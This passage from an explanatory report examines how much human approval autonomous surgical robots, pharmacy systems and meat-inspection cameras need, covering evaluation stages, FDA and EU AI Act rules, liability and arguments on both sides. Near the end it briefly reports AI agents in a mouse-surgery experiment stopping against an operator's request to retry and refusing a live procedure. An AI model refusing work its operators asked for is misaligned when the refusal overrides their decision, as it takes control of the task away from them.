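| Supervised use | It operates while a surgeon watches, first on a few selected patients, then in larger studies and a randomised trial | 1 to 3 | How it performs without a supervisor |
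| Monitored release | Hospitals use it routinely and report every result | 4 | Very rare failures |

Silent running can provide thousands of real cases without risk to patients. A team could record which tube the robot would have clipped and compare that with the surgeon's choice. But because the surgeon's movements determine each new image, silent running tests the robot's decisions but not its ability to carry them out.

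When a surgeon intervenes to prevent harm during supervised use, developers should count it as a failure of the robot. Otherwise they measure how safe the robot and surgeon are together, which is weak evidence of how safe the robot is alone. Some interventions will have been unnecessary, so independent reviewers need to judge them from the recordings.

Monitoring after release can also miss problems. Suppose hospitals agree to suspend a robot if it causes seven or more injuries in 1,000 operations. A robot with an acceptable injury rate of 0.3% would reach that number about 3% of the time. A robot with twice that rate would reach it only about 39% of the time, so the rule would usually miss the problem in the first 1,000 operations.

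Hospitals often adopt robots before the evaluation is complete. *Evaluation status of current and emerging minimally invasive robotic surgical platforms* found most platforms between stages 0 and 2b. Only Intuitive's had completed all the stages, after more than twenty years. Among Kalata and colleagues' patients, the share of gallbladder removals done with robotic assistance rose from 0.1% in 2010 to 5.2% in 2019, four years before their study reported the higher injury rate.

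### Why pharmacies and food plants can test faster

An average American community pharmacy fills more than 1,000 prescriptions a week. A lamb line that cuts ten carcasses a minute processes 1,000 in under two hours, and a camera that inspects 140 chickens a minute checks 1,000 in about seven minutes. In most of these tests, people can see the result at once and correct a mistake before it hurts anyone.

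American surgeons remove about 800,000 gallbladders a year, so there are enough operations for a large trial. But one robot doing ten a week would need almost two years to reach 1,000, and each operation would expose a patient to the risk the trial was meant to measure. Some injuries would become apparent only months later. Testing on 1,000 live animals would be slow, expensive and hard to justify, and it would still leave doubts about how the robot would perform on human patients.

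High volume doesn't solve every testing problem in pharmacies and food plants. To show that a dispensing machine makes a fatal error less than once in a million packages, a pharmacy group would need about three million packages without a fatal error. Somebody would have to check them all, because staff reports would miss some errors.

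## Which decisions the law reserves for a person

Some laws specify who must make a decision, so a machine could not lawfully take over every task even if it passed the tests in the previous section. Other laws require only that somebody be able to step in, and some let the machine work alone. The table lists the main rules in the United States and the European Union at the end of 2026.

| Act | Who must do it | Source of the rule |
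|---|---|---|
| Operating on a patient (US) | A licensed practitioner, who may use a robot | State licensing laws |
| Overseeing AI in a medical device (EU) | A competent person chosen by the hospital, but only from August 2028 | AI Act |
| Prescribing a medicine (US) | A licensed practitioner, apart from pilots such as Utah's | Federal and state law |
| Judging whether a prescription suits the patient (US) | Generally a pharmacist | State pharmacy rules |
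| Checking that the package holds the right medicine (US) | A pharmacist, a technician or a machine, depending on the state | State pharmacy rules |
| Inspecting a carcass (US) | A government inspector | Federal statutes |
| Declaring meat unfit to eat (EU) | An official veterinarian | EU food-control rules |
| Picking tablets or cutting meat | Nobody in particular | Only general safety rules apply |

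These rules mostly reserve two of the four steps of a task, deciding and checking, for people. They regulate acting much less, so a robot may already pick medicines and divide carcasses without anyone's approval.

### How the FDA treats added autonomy

No US federal statute forbids a robot from cutting a patient by itself. The FDA decides whether a company may sell the robot and for what purpose, and the states license surgeons. The FDA puts devices into Class I (low risk), Class II (moderate) or Class III (high), and the class largely determines how a new device reaches the market.

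| Route | What the maker must show | Surgical example |
|---|---|---|
| 510(k) clearance | The device is substantially equivalent to a "predicate", a similar device already on the market | Maestro, which moves the surgeon's camera |
| De Novo | No predicate exists, but the risk is low or moderate and specific controls can manage it | MIRA, a miniature teleoperated robot |
| Premarket approval | The device is safe and effective on its own evidence, usually including clinical trials | A scanner that looks for cancer at the edge of removed breast tissue (under review in 2025) |

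The examples come from Guzman and colleagues, who add that premarket approval is rare for AI surgical tools.

A device can differ technically from its predicate and still get 510(k) clearance if the difference does not raise different questions of safety and effectiveness. Autonomy can easily raise such questions. Suppose a company modifies a teleoperated robot to find and clip the cystic duct by itself. The older version would be a poor predicate because the surgeon identified the duct, so the FDA never had to ask whether the robot could. Without a suitable predicate, the new device falls into Class III and needs premarket approval, unless the company persuades the FDA that the De Novo route is enough.

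Agler gives companies the same warning, that a Class II device may need premarket approval once they add autonomy. The FDA has not always required it. It cleared TSolution One, the bone-milling robot, through the 510(k) route and authorized AquaBeam, the prostate water jet, through De Novo. Both follow a plan that a surgeon has approved. A robot that chose for itself which tissue to remove would have a weaker case for either route.

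Agler's August 2026 presentation lists six risks of autonomy. Three were discussed earlier: errors too fast to stop, failure to adapt to the patient, and loss of awareness. The other three are direct harm (such as uncontrolled bleeding or a wrongly delivered drug), automation bias, and its opposite, in which users reject sound advice from the machine.

The presentation suggests reducing these risks to an acceptable level through bench tests, animal studies, clinical studies, precision and accuracy tests, algorithm validation, and human factors testing, which examines how people use the device. Of these, only clinical studies and human factors testing can show whether a supervising surgeon would notice an error in time. The presentation doesn't set a number of trials or an acceptable failure rate, so the FDA has to judge both for each device.

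### Advice, updates and the surgeon's licence

Under US law, some software that only gives advice is not a medical device. Agler sets out four conditions. The software must not process medical images or physiological signals, it must display or analyse medical information, it must give recommendations to a health professional, and that professional must be able to review the basis for them independently. The FDA also regulates software that gives time-critical advice.

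A program that explains to a pharmacist why two drugs may interact could meet all four conditions, but one that labels the cystic duct in live video could not, because it processes images. The exemption depends partly on human oversight, so software would no longer qualify if a company removed the professional who reviews its recommendations. However, the exemption requires only that the professional be able to review the reasons for a recommendation, not that anyone has time to do so.

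For software updates, a company can agree a predetermined change control plan with the FDA, which lets it make certain changes later without a new application. Guzman and colleagues, who favour such plans, describe three parts. For the duct-labelling program, they might look like this:

1. The description of modifications states that the company will retrain the same model each year on video from more hospitals.
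2. The modification protocol states how the company will test each new version, and that it may release a version only if it misses no more ducts than the old one, including in inflamed gallbladders.
3. The impact assessment weighs the benefits against the risks, for instance that the new version does better on average but worse with one make of camera.

Such a plan covers only changes that keep a device's intended use, so a manufacturer could not use one to turn a program that labels the duct into a robot that clips it.

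State laws generally treat surgery as part of practising medicine, which only licensed people may do, and a robot can't hold a licence. Hospitals decide which surgeons may use which robots. Federal law stops the FDA from interfering with a practitioner's use of a legally marketed device on a patient, so a surgeon may use a robot for an operation that its label doesn't mention.

These laws make a licensed person responsible for the operation, but they don't generally say how closely that person must control the machine. Whether a surgeon has to approve each cut, watch the robot or just be nearby depends on the device's instructions, the hospital's policies and what a court would consider competent care. Even when a surgeon operates the robot remotely, it is unsettled which aspects are device issues and which concern licensing, credentials or liability. That question is on the agenda for the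 Society for Robotic Surgery's July meeting, *Regulatory Boundaries and Emerging Frameworks in Robotic, Incisionless, and Distributed Surgery* (2026).

### Article 14 of the EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act has a general rule on human oversight, Article 14. It applies to "high-risk" AI systems, which include medical devices that use AI and need an outside body's assessment before sale. The text, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, requires companies to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The people in charge of oversight must be able to:

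- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves abnormally
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or override or reverse its output
- intervene, or stop the system so that it halts in a safe state.

Oversight measures must match the system's risks, its level of autonomy and how people use it. Another article requires the hospital or other user to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

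Article 14 of the EU AI Act does not require a person to approve a robot's actions in advance. A surgical robot could satisfy it with live supervision, provided the surgeon can intervene in practice. The article requires prior confirmation only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, where two people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

That condition may be hard to meet if the robot moves too fast for anyone to stop it. The maker would then need to add a pause or a fixed limit. The words "safe state" also matter, because freezing the arm while a vessel is bleeding would not make the patient safe.

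*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) explains that the Act has other requirements for matters such as risk management, accuracy and robustness. Human oversight is meant particularly for the risks that remain after a company has met those requirements.

The rule on automation bias looks weaker. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that the Act focuses on the system's provider, although the bias also comes from how people use the system, and that a duty to make people aware of the bias is hard to enforce. A company could put a warning in the manual and claim to have complied, but the warning would not give a busy pharmacist more time to check.

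### The 2026 amendments

As of December 2026, no surgical robot has to comply with Article 14. The European Union postponed the rule in the Digital Omnibus on AI, a set of amendments that took effect on 27 July 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attributes the postponement to delays in technical standards and in setting up national authorities. The high-risk rules will now apply to AI in medical devices and other regulated products from 2 August 2028. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) notes that this date is fixed, so companies shouldn't expect another delay if the standards are late again.

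If a company sells the first unit of a robot before August 2028, it can keep selling that model afterwards without meeting the new rules, as long as it does not significantly change the design. A hospital could therefore install a newly built robot in 2029 that is exempt from Article 14. Systems intended for public authorities, which may include robots for some public hospitals, must still comply by 2 August 2030. Retraining a robot's control policy could also end the exemption if it counts as a significant change.

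Caroli (2026), in *What the EU AI Omnibus Deal Changes for the AI Act*, reports that the European Parliament wanted to exempt medical devices and all the other regulated products from the Act, arguing that existing safety laws already covered them. The final compromise moved only machinery out, so medical devices remain under the Act.

*AI omnibus* (2026), a statement from the industry association DIGITALEUROPE, welcomed the change for machinery and claimed it would save a typical small manufacturer up to €600,000 in the first year. It complained that makers of medical devices still had to satisfy two overlapping laws. The amendments offer these companies some relief. By 2 August 2027, the Commission must specify which AI Act duties it can limit because another law already gives equal or better protection. It could limit the human oversight duty, but only if the overall level of protection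 stays the same.

### Machinery in food plants and pharmacies

EU law treats meat-cutting robots as machinery, and generally also robots that pick boxes in a pharmacy. The new Machinery Regulation replaces a 2006 directive and applies from 20 January 2027, according to *The new European Machinery Regulation*, a page by BAuA, Germany's federal institute for occupational safety. The regulation's main purpose is to prevent machines from injuring people. It does not require a person to approve what the machine cuts or picks.

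Six categories of machinery need an outside assessment before sale. According to a European Parliament summary, these include safety components whose behaviour evolves through machine learning. A learned program that recognises a worker's hand and stops the blade would count because it has a safety function. One that only decides where to divide a lamb carcass normally would not, even if its task is harder.

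*The new machinery regulation is published*, by the European farm machinery association CEMA, reports new requirements for autonomous machines that move around a site, including the possibility of a human supervisor. These requirements do not apply to a robot bolted to the floor of a meat plant.

The Commission has to add requirements equivalent to Article 14 to the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which reproduces the amendments. Article 14 itself will not apply directly to machinery, even after that date. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* explains that a manufacturer should therefore not need a separate assessment under the AI Act.

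Social Europe's *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers* objects that this leaves workers in a "two-year limbo". It says the Machinery Regulation has no equivalent to the AI Act's rules on matters such as training data and bias. BAuA says the regulation does set requirements for AI-driven machines. Both can be right, because a law can require a machine to be safe without regulating how its maker chooses training data.

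The AI Act's postponed rules would not have applied to machinery before August 2028 even if machinery had stayed in the Act, so moving it out did not cause the delay. The rules do not yet apply to medical devices either. The move would weaken protection only if the Commission's new requirements were late or less strict, and the amendments forbid the Commission to set a lower level of protection.

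The amendments also narrow the definition of a safety component to exclude AI that companies use only for quality control unrelated to safety. A camera that grades chicken fillets by colour is clearly outside the definition, but one that looks for faeces is harder to classify because missing them could make someone ill.

### Who must check a prescription

US federal law allows a pharmacy to dispense a prescription drug only on the order of a practitioner "licensed by law to administer such drug". The states decide who can be licensed. Utah's renewal pilot is possible because the state agreed to relax some of its own rules for it.

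A bill in Congress, the Healthy Technology Act of 2025, would go further. It would let an AI system count as a practitioner who can prescribe, provided that the state authorises the system and the FDA has approved, cleared or otherwise authorised it as a device. Representative David Schweikert introduced the bill in January 2025, after introducing a similar one in 2023. It went to a House committee and does not appear to have advanced since. It will lapse unless it passes before this Congress ends in early January 2027.

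State rules usually require a pharmacist to judge a prescription. California's rules, for example, allow only a pharmacist, or an intern under a pharmacist's supervision, to evaluate and interpret a prescription or the clinical data in a patient's record. Software can raise a warning, but a pharmacist has to decide what to do about it.

The federal law on Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people with low incomes, requires a review of each prescription for problems such as drug interactions, duplicates, allergies and wrong doses before the patient receives the medicine. The law does not say that a person must do this screening, and software does much of it.

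The final check of the package is less strictly reserved for pharmacists:

| Place | Who or what may do the final check | What a pharmacist must still do |
|---|---|---|
| California hospitals with a clinical pharmacy programme | One technician may check another's work on ward stock and single doses for inpatients | Review and approve the patients' orders first |
| Great Britain | A specially trained technician | Judge whether the prescription suits the patient |
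| Texas | An automated system | Check each new prescription and the medicines that go into the machine |

Texas has the clearest rule for robots. A pharmacy may skip the pharmacist's check of the finished package only if the process is fully automatic from when the pharmacist releases the prescription until the labelled package comes out. The pharmacy must also test the system's accuracy at the start and keep monitoring it.

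This arrangement fits the evidence on pharmacy robots well because it puts a pharmacist at two points where errors tend to occur, ordering and loading. But the rule cannot ensure that the pharmacist notices a mistake, as the San Francisco overdose showed.

### Who must inspect a carcass

US law is strictest about meat. The Federal Meat Inspection Act requires government "inspectors appointed for that purpose" to examine each carcass after slaughter, and a similar statute requires government inspection of every bird. A plant may use a camera to find diseased birds, but the camera's results can't replace the inspector's judgment.

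In the late 1990s, the Department of Agriculture tried a system in which plant employees examined carcasses while government inspectors watched the employees. The inspectors' union sued, and in 2000 a federal appeals court ruled against the department because its inspectors would be "inspecting people not carcasses". The department then placed an inspector at a fixed point on each line to look at every carcass after plant employees had sorted them, and the court accepted this arrangement in 2002.

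The ruling concerned employees, but its reasoning would probably apply to cameras too. If a plant used a camera to sort carcasses and the government inspector watched only the camera's screen, or examined only a sample of carcasses, the arrangement would look much like the one the court rejected. Congress would probably have to change the law before a machine could take over the inspection.

The statutes do not set how long an inspector must look. Under the newer poultry inspection system, most plants may process up to 140 chickens a minute, with one inspector at the end of the line:

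*60 seconds ÷ 140 birds = 0.43 seconds per bird.*

In early 2026, the department proposed raising this limit to 175, which some plants had already reached with special permission. That would leave 0.34 seconds, only slightly longer than an alert person takes to react to something they see. A second proposal would remove the fixed limit of 1,106 pigs an hour in plants that use the newer pig inspection system. The department made the same change in 2019, but a federal court struck it down in 2021 because the department had not considered worker safety.

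The limits will not change unless the department issues a final rule. Under either proposal, the law would still require a person to inspect every carcass, but that person could have less time to make each decision.

Under the HACCP rules, a person must also review a meat plant's production records before the plant ships a batch, to confirm that the process stayed within its limits and that staff corrected any failure. Where practicable, the reviewer should be someone who did not make the records. Machines may do the cutting, the cooking and the temperature measurements.

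The European Union also requires inspection of every carcass, but it gives the official veterinarian more help. Official assistants can do much of the work under the veterinarian's responsibility, and in poultry slaughterhouses the plant's staff may also help. The veterinarian must declare meat unfit for people to eat if it fails the legal conditions.

A camera can serve as another assistant in this system by flagging a dark liver or a smear of faeces, and a plant can use the camera's records to find problems on farms. The veterinarian still makes the final decision about the meat. EU rules would therefore allow the Danish arrangement in which a camera shows an operator where to look, but they do not allow a camera to pass or condemn carcasses by itself.

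### Who pays when something goes wrong

After an injury, a court may divide the blame among the person who used the machine, the organisation that ran it and the company that made it. Each faces a different kind of claim.

| Party | Typical claim | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Surgeon, pharmacist or other operator | Careless use or supervision | A surgeon fails to notice a perforated bowel |
| Hospital, pharmacy or plant | Poor training, staffing, maintenance or procedures | A hospital lets an untrained surgeon use a robot |
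| Maker | A defective design, faulty manufacture or inadequate warnings | A robot's arm moves by itself |

Of the US robotic surgery lawsuits that Keenan and colleagues reviewed, 82.2% alleged negligent surgery and 31.1% alleged that the patient had not given informed consent, often because nobody had explained how little experience the surgeon had with the robot. Defendants won 77.8% of the verdicts between 2014 and 2021. In one case that a family won, a woman had died of sepsis after a robotic hysterectomy because staff missed a leak from her bowel. Damages were $1.2 million, and the verdict put 40% of the blame on the surgeon, 40% on a staffing agency and 20% on the hospital.

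A maker may also have duties towards the hospital. In *Taylor v. Intuitive Surgical* (2017), a patient suffered serious complications when a surgeon used the da Vinci robot to remove his prostate. It was the surgeon's first such operation without an experienced colleague present. Washington State's Supreme Court ruled that the company had to warn the hospital as well as the surgeon about the robot's risks, because the hospital decides who may use it.

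The FDA review route affects who can be sued. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the US Supreme Court held that federal law blocks most state-law claims that a device with premarket approval was unsafe. In 1996, the court had allowed such claims against a 510(k) device. If added autonomy moves a robot to premarket approval, patients should benefit from stronger evidence, but anyone the robot injures may find it harder to sue the maker. They might then have to seek compensation from the surgeon and the hospital, even though the surgeon controlled less of the operation.

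Guzman and colleagues also note that when one company makes the robot and another writes its AI software, current US rules don't make clear which of them must monitor performance, report adverse events and answer for failures.

### The EU's new Product Liability Directive

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive makes it easier to claim compensation from manufacturers. It covers products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. The 1985 directive still covers older products, so both will apply for years.

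Under both directives, an injured person does not have to prove that the maker was careless. They must show that the product was defective, that they suffered harm and that the defect caused it. The new directive makes several changes that matter for robots and AI:

- Software counts as a product, whether it comes inside a machine or separately.
- A maker can be liable for a defect that appears after the sale if it comes from an update, or from a missing security update, that was under the maker's control.
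- When judging whether a product is defective, a court must consider the effects of its ability to keep learning.
- If the injured person presents a plausible case, a court can order the maker to disclose evidence. If the maker refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective.
- A court can also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claim is likely to be right.

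The last two changes could make a large difference in a dispute like the one over TruDi. Without them, a patient who cannot get the system's logs or pay an expert to interpret them may be unable to show whether the software failed.

The directive also protects the patient when both the machine and its supervisor fail. If a defective robot starts to cut the wrong duct and the surgeon presses the stop button too late, the surgeon's mistake does not reduce what the maker owes the patient. The maker may try to recover part of the money from the hospital under national law.

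Each country's own law still governs claims against surgeons and hospitals for poor care, because the directive covers products, not services. A food plant is usually the maker of its product, so it can be liable if someone breaks a tooth on a bone fragment in a chicken fillet, whether a person or a robot did the cutting. The plant may then have a claim against the robot's manufacturer under their contract, but not under the directive, which compensates only individual people.

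### The moral crumple zone

The law can also hold the wrong person responsible. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for cases in which the blame for an automated system's failure falls on a person who had little control over it. In her comparison, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame and protects the system and the company behind it, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash and protects the people inside.

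One of her examples is the death of Elaine Herzberg, whom a self-driving Uber test car hit in Arizona in 2018. The car's software failed to identify Herzberg correctly as she crossed the road, and Uber had switched off the car's built-in emergency braking while the computer was driving. Prosecutors did not charge Uber, but they charged the safety driver, who had been looking at her phone. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. The driver had a duty to watch the road, but Uber had given her the kind of long, uneventful task during which people predictably stop paying attention.

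Surgeons who supervise autonomous robots could end up in the same position. A state licence makes the surgeon responsible for the operation, and the robot's instructions will probably require the surgeon to watch and intervene. If the robot makes an irreversible cut faster than anyone could stop it, the surgeon is still the obvious person to sue. A pharmacist who has to approve hundreds of AI recommendations a day would face a similar risk.

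Some people blamed after a failure had real control, so they were not in a moral crumple zone. The nurse convicted after the Vanderbilt death, for example, had several chances to read the name on the vial, even though the cabinet's design made her mistake more likely. Sterz and colleagues' four conditions for effective oversight help to separate such cases from moral crumple zones. If the supervisor met all four, it is reasonable to hold them responsible for not acting. If the machine or the employer took away their power to intervene, their knowledge of the situation or their ability to pay attention, more of the blame belongs there.

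Social Europe argues for this division in the workplace, with responsibility resting on those who design, make and deploy a machine. Its example is a forklift whose AI fails to brake for a pedestrian and leaves no record of why. Investigators can easily establish what the driver did, but without a record they cannot easily establish what the software did, so the driver is easier to blame.

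## Arguments for keeping or removing the human decision

The law reserves some decisions for people, but not everyone agrees that it should. Elon Musk takes an extreme view. According to Future Medicine's *Three Years to Redundancy?*, he has said that Optimus, the humanoid robot Tesla is developing, will rival surgeons in about three years and that applying to medical school is now "pointless". Most surgeons and robot developers disagree over the narrower question of what a machine may do without a person's approval.

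### Unusual cases and irreversible steps

One argument for keeping a surgeon in charge is that operations are unpredictable. Khanna, Raison and colleagues (2025), in *At the cutting edge*, point out that even a routine operation can bring unexpected findings, odd anatomy or changes left by earlier surgery. They add that surgeons use practical knowledge they can't put into words, and suggest that AI may never reproduce it.

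Surgery is unpredictable, but the claim about unspoken knowledge is weaker, because robots can now learn from recordings instead of written rules. A better reason for doubt is that some events rarely appear in those recordings. Axel Krieger, whose laboratory developed the gallbladder robot SRT-H, claims that it is a step towards robots that can work in the "messy, unpredictable reality of actual patient care" (quoted in Danford, 2025). The tests on selected pig organs can't show that, so his claim is still mostly a hope.

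Surgeons also do worse in unusual cases, so it would be unfair to compare the robot with a surgeon who handles every case well. A robot could be less skilled than a surgeon in unusual cases and still be safe if it detected them and handed over to a surgeon in time.

A second argument is that a mistake in an irreversible step does far more harm than a short delay, so a person should approve that step even if the machine does the rest. NDTV's *An AI Agent Just Performed A Brain Operation* describes a mouse experiment that followed this rule. An AI agent chose one of 19 gene therapies, worked out where to inject it and controlled the robotic rig. A human surgeon opened the skull, and a veterinarian approved every irreversible step and held an emergency stop.

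In that experiment, the rig lost track of its position, and the software calculated a target at 34 mm on an axis that reached only 30 mm. A fixed safety limit blocked the movement, and the agent stopped even though its operator asked it to try again. This is one company founder's account of an experiment on one mouse, but it shows why human approval for irreversible steps should add to fixed limits rather than replace them.

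### Consent and the patient's own priorities

Some surgical decisions have no medically correct answer. A surgeon removing a cancerous prostate can cut widely to lower the risk of leaving cancer behind, or cut closer to the prostate to spare the nerves needed for an erection. Two patients with the same scan may reasonably want different things. A robot trained on recordings of operations would reproduce the balance those surgeons struck, unless someone told it what the patient preferred.

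Jacobs, a surgeon who has also had major surgery, argues for a personal relationship between patient and surgeon. He describes how much it reassured him to see his surgeon before and after the operation, and says patients must know who or what is operating and who is accountable. Patients interviewed for *Patients’ perceptions of ethical issues in semi-autonomous robot-assisted surgery* similarly wanted to know which parts the surgeon would do and which the robot would.

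Patient choice can also support giving robots more autonomy. In *Who Should Govern Surgical AI?*, written for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, Singer (2026) argues that because patients bear the risks, they should be free to accept or decline AI-assisted care. On this view, a profession that denied a willing patient the robot would be overriding the patient's priorities.

Patients can't make a fully informed choice about a new robot because nobody yet knows how often it causes a rare injury, which is the most important number for their decision. Consent also happens before the operation. The patient can discuss foreseeable choices in advance, and the surgeon can build the answers into the plan, but if the surgeon finds something unexpected, the patient is unconscious and someone has to judge what they would have wanted. Consent therefore requires a conversation beforehand and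 a person available to handle surprises, but it doesn't require a person to approve every movement.

### Accountability and taking over

The accountability argument is that a person should make the decision because somebody should answer for a serious mistake and a machine can't. *Evolving surgical teams in the age of artificial intelligence and robotics* (Granados and colleagues, 2026), a paper led from King's College London, gives this as one of three reasons to expect surgeons to remain the main decision-makers. The others are that AI will struggle with emergencies and first-of-their-kind operations, and that surgeons usually understand the situation in the operating room best. Granados and colleagues would have the AI offer several next steps, each with its estimated chance of a good outcome, for the surgeon to choose from or change.

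Having someone to blame doesn't by itself make the patient safer. *Autonomous Robotic Surgery* describes an international survey with more than 10,900 responses in which people blamed the surgeon for harm caused by a fully autonomous robot, even when the surgeon played no part in the decision. Singer proposes that "liability should follow control, not tradition", with makers answering for defects and clinicians for the decisions they control. If the law worked this way, accountability would no longer be a reason to keep a person in a decision they can't really influence.

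A stronger argument for keeping a human involved is that someone may need to take over, even if the machine makes better decisions than any surgeon. A robot can lose power or reach a situation it can't handle while the patient is still open. In the mouse experiment, one AI model completed a practice run with water and graph paper but refused to perform the live procedure. According to NDTV, its stated reason was that an interruption could leave a needle in the animal's brain.

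Khanna and colleagues want hospitals to have a plan for a surgical team to finish an operation by hand. This requires a surgeon nearby who has kept their manual skills, but who does not have to approve each step. A spine surgeon interviewed in *AI in the OR* (Congdon, 2026) says that training programmes already worry about how to teach basic techniques when so much technology is available.

### Human error and the shortage of surgeons

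Tired people make mistakes, and machines don't get tired. In Science Friday's *A Robot Performed Surgery All By Itself* (2025), Krieger suggests that a surgeon late in the day could let the robot do parts of an operation, stepping in if necessary. Agler also lists fewer fatigue-related errors as one potential benefit of autonomy.

But a machine that doesn't tire can still make more mistakes than a tired surgeon, and nobody has compared the two for cutting soft tissue in patients. Krieger's arrangement would also leave the tired surgeon watching for rare failures, which is hard even for someone who is well rested.

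Adding a person doesn't always improve a good machine's decisions. Granados and colleagues cite evidence that people and AI working together do worse on average than the better of the two alone, especially when making decisions. This matches Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone's (2024) analysis of about 100 experiments, in which the combination tended to help when people were better than the AI and to hurt when the AI was better. Few of those experiments resembled surgery, but they suggest that a human decision could become less valuable as the machine improves, which counts against Granados and colleagues' recommendation to keep the surgeon in charge.

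One argument for letting robots operate without a human decision is the shortage of surgical care. Granados and colleagues estimate that the world falls short by about 143 million operations a year, and Krieger expects surgeons' caseloads to double within ten years. *Toward autonomous robotic-assisted and microrobotic surgery* describes a possible future in which robots could operate in emergencies or in places without an expert surgeon.

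This vision conflicts with another of Krieger's commitments, "Always surgeon supervision". If one surgeon must watch one robot throughout, the robot may make the work easier but won't let the surgeon treat many more patients. Suppose instead that one surgeon supervises four robots, each of which needs help 10% of the time, independently of the others. At least two would need help at once about 5% of the time:

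*1 − 0.9⁴ − 4 × 0.1 × 0.9³ ≈ 0.05.*

If one of those patients was bleeding, the surgeon would have to leave the other waiting. Robots would therefore relieve the shortage only if they rarely needed urgent help or if other staff could give it.

Where there is no surgeon, the alternative to the robot may be no operation. If a condition killed 20% of untreated patients and 5% of those treated by a robot, the robot would save many lives even if a surgeon would have lost only 1%. But surgical robots often cost more than $1 million each, according to Jacobs, and Granados and colleagues concede that the health systems with the most to gain can't afford such technology. They also warn of companies testing products in poorer countries under weaker rules than at home.

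The shortage argument is more convincing for prescriptions. Software that renews them doesn't need an expensive robot, and it can pass difficult cases to a doctor who isn't in the room.

### Defibrillators and insulin pumps

Some medical devices already take serious actions without human approval. Agler's examples are implanted heart devices that correct abnormal rhythms and insulin pumps that adjust the dose automatically. Both are closed-loop devices, which measure something in the body, respond and measure again.

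An implanted defibrillator treats ventricular fibrillation, in which the heart's lower chambers quiver and stop pumping blood. If the device detects enough heartbeats too close together, it charges for a few seconds, normally checks that the dangerous rhythm is still there, and gives a shock. Patients lose consciousness within seconds, and without resuscitation their chance of survival falls by roughly 7 to 10 percentage points a minute. If a doctor needed two minutes to read the signal and approve the shock, 14 to 20 more of every 100 such patients could die.

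The value of requiring approval depends on the balance between two kinds of harm:

*gain from approval = machine's error rate × share of errors the person catches × harm per error − harm from delay and wrong refusals.*

For a defibrillator, the delay does far more harm than approval could prevent. An unnecessary shock is painful and frightening but seldom fatal.

Doctors also have long experience with implanted defibrillators, which they first used in a patient in 1980. In MADIT-II, a trial of 1,232 people with hearts weakened by a heart attack, 14.2% of those with a defibrillator died over an average of 20 months, compared with 19.8% of those without one.

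Implanted defibrillators still make mistakes, but doctors have reduced these by changing the settings, without approving individual shocks. In MADIT-RIT, a 2012 trial of 1,500 patients, about 20% of those with conventional settings received treatment they didn't need, and 6.6% died. Among patients whose devices were set to treat only heart rates of at least 200 beats a minute, 4% received unneeded treatment and 3.2% died. Faulty hardware can also cause mistakes. In 2007 Medtronic stopped selling a type of heart wire that tended to fracture, because the device could mistake electrical noise from a broken wire for a dangerous rhythm.

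In an automated insulin pump, a sensor under the skin typically measures glucose every five minutes, and software raises or lowers the insulin supply in response. Too much insulin can kill, and five minutes is in principle long enough for a person to approve each change. But there are up to 288 changes a day, many while the patient is asleep. In a six-month trial of 168 people published in 2019, automatic adjustment raised the share of time that glucose stayed in the target range from 61% to 71%. The share stayed at 59% in the comparison group, who used a sensor and a pump without automatic control.

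These devices show that a person need not approve every serious medical act. They are acceptable because the task is narrow, the device can measure the signal it needs, and approval would come too late or be needed too often. They are also acceptable because years of evidence show that patients do better with them, but that evidence does not apply to a new surgical robot.

People still make important decisions about closed-loop devices, but at a different point. A doctor chooses the patient and the settings, and the patient consents. A dying patient with an implanted defibrillator can ask for its shocks to be switched off. With most automatic insulin pumps, the user still enters meals, because the sensor can't detect food the person is about to eat. With many public defibrillators, the machine detects whether a shock is needed, but a bystander presses the button after making sure nobody is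 touching the patient.

Even Granados and colleagues, who want surgeons to remain in charge, expect future resuscitation machines in operating rooms to give shocks by themselves.

### Who should write the rules

The people making these arguments often have something to gain. In a 2026 commentary in *JAMA Surgery*, surgeons call for their profession to lead the governance of surgical AI. According to Singer, they object that current rules don't define "human oversight" in an operating room, where people may have only seconds to decide. They also fear that engineers, managers and regulators will write the rules without them. The complaint about the missing definition is reasonable, since a surgeon can't work out from a general duty of oversight when to intervene.

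Singer replies that putting surgeons in charge would replace one group of insiders with another. He compares this to laws restricting what nurse practitioners may do, which he says limit competition, often with little evidence that they benefit patients. He would rely on clear liability, open reporting of failures, and independent evaluators who inform patients but can't block a product.

His warning about self-interest is sound, but his alternative depends heavily on learning from injuries after they happen. Compensation can't repair an injured bile duct, and a rare fault may show up in open reporting only after thousands of operations. Granados and colleagues want more control before devices are sold. They suggest more autonomous robots may need a stricter FDA class, and want regulators to stop "predicate creep", in which companies add major features to a device while claiming it is equivalent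 to an older one. They also ask for specific rules on updating and retesting systems that keep learning after approval.

These proposals would largely preserve surgeons' authority. One of the paper's authors, Prokar Dasgupta, said in epocrates' *AI surgical robots are coming, but regulation isn’t ready* (2026) that surgeons "must continue to be the chief decision-makers". He is a robotic surgeon himself, so he has an interest in keeping that authority. Several of the paper's authors also wrote the paper by Khanna and colleagues, so the two papers are not independent support for the same view. Developers such as Krieger have the opposite interest, because their work gains value if hospitals adopt autonomous robots. Krieger's insistence on supervision is therefore more persuasive than his optimism about what the robots can do.

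Pharmacists and food inspectors have jobs at stake too. In a 2020 statement, the American Society of Health-System Pharmacists supported AI in pharmacy but wanted pharmacists to help design, test and oversee it. The American Federation of Government Employees, which represents federal meat inspectors, brought the court case that stopped inspectors from merely watching plant employees. The union would lose members if there were fewer inspection posts. These interests don't make either organisation wrong, and pharmacists and inspectors know of problems that a machine's maker may overlook. But evidence that their checks catch errors should count for more than their saying that the checks are necessary.

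### The camera and the cystic duct

During a single gallbladder removal, a robot might both move the camera and divide the cystic duct. The table compares these two tasks with the closed-loop devices.

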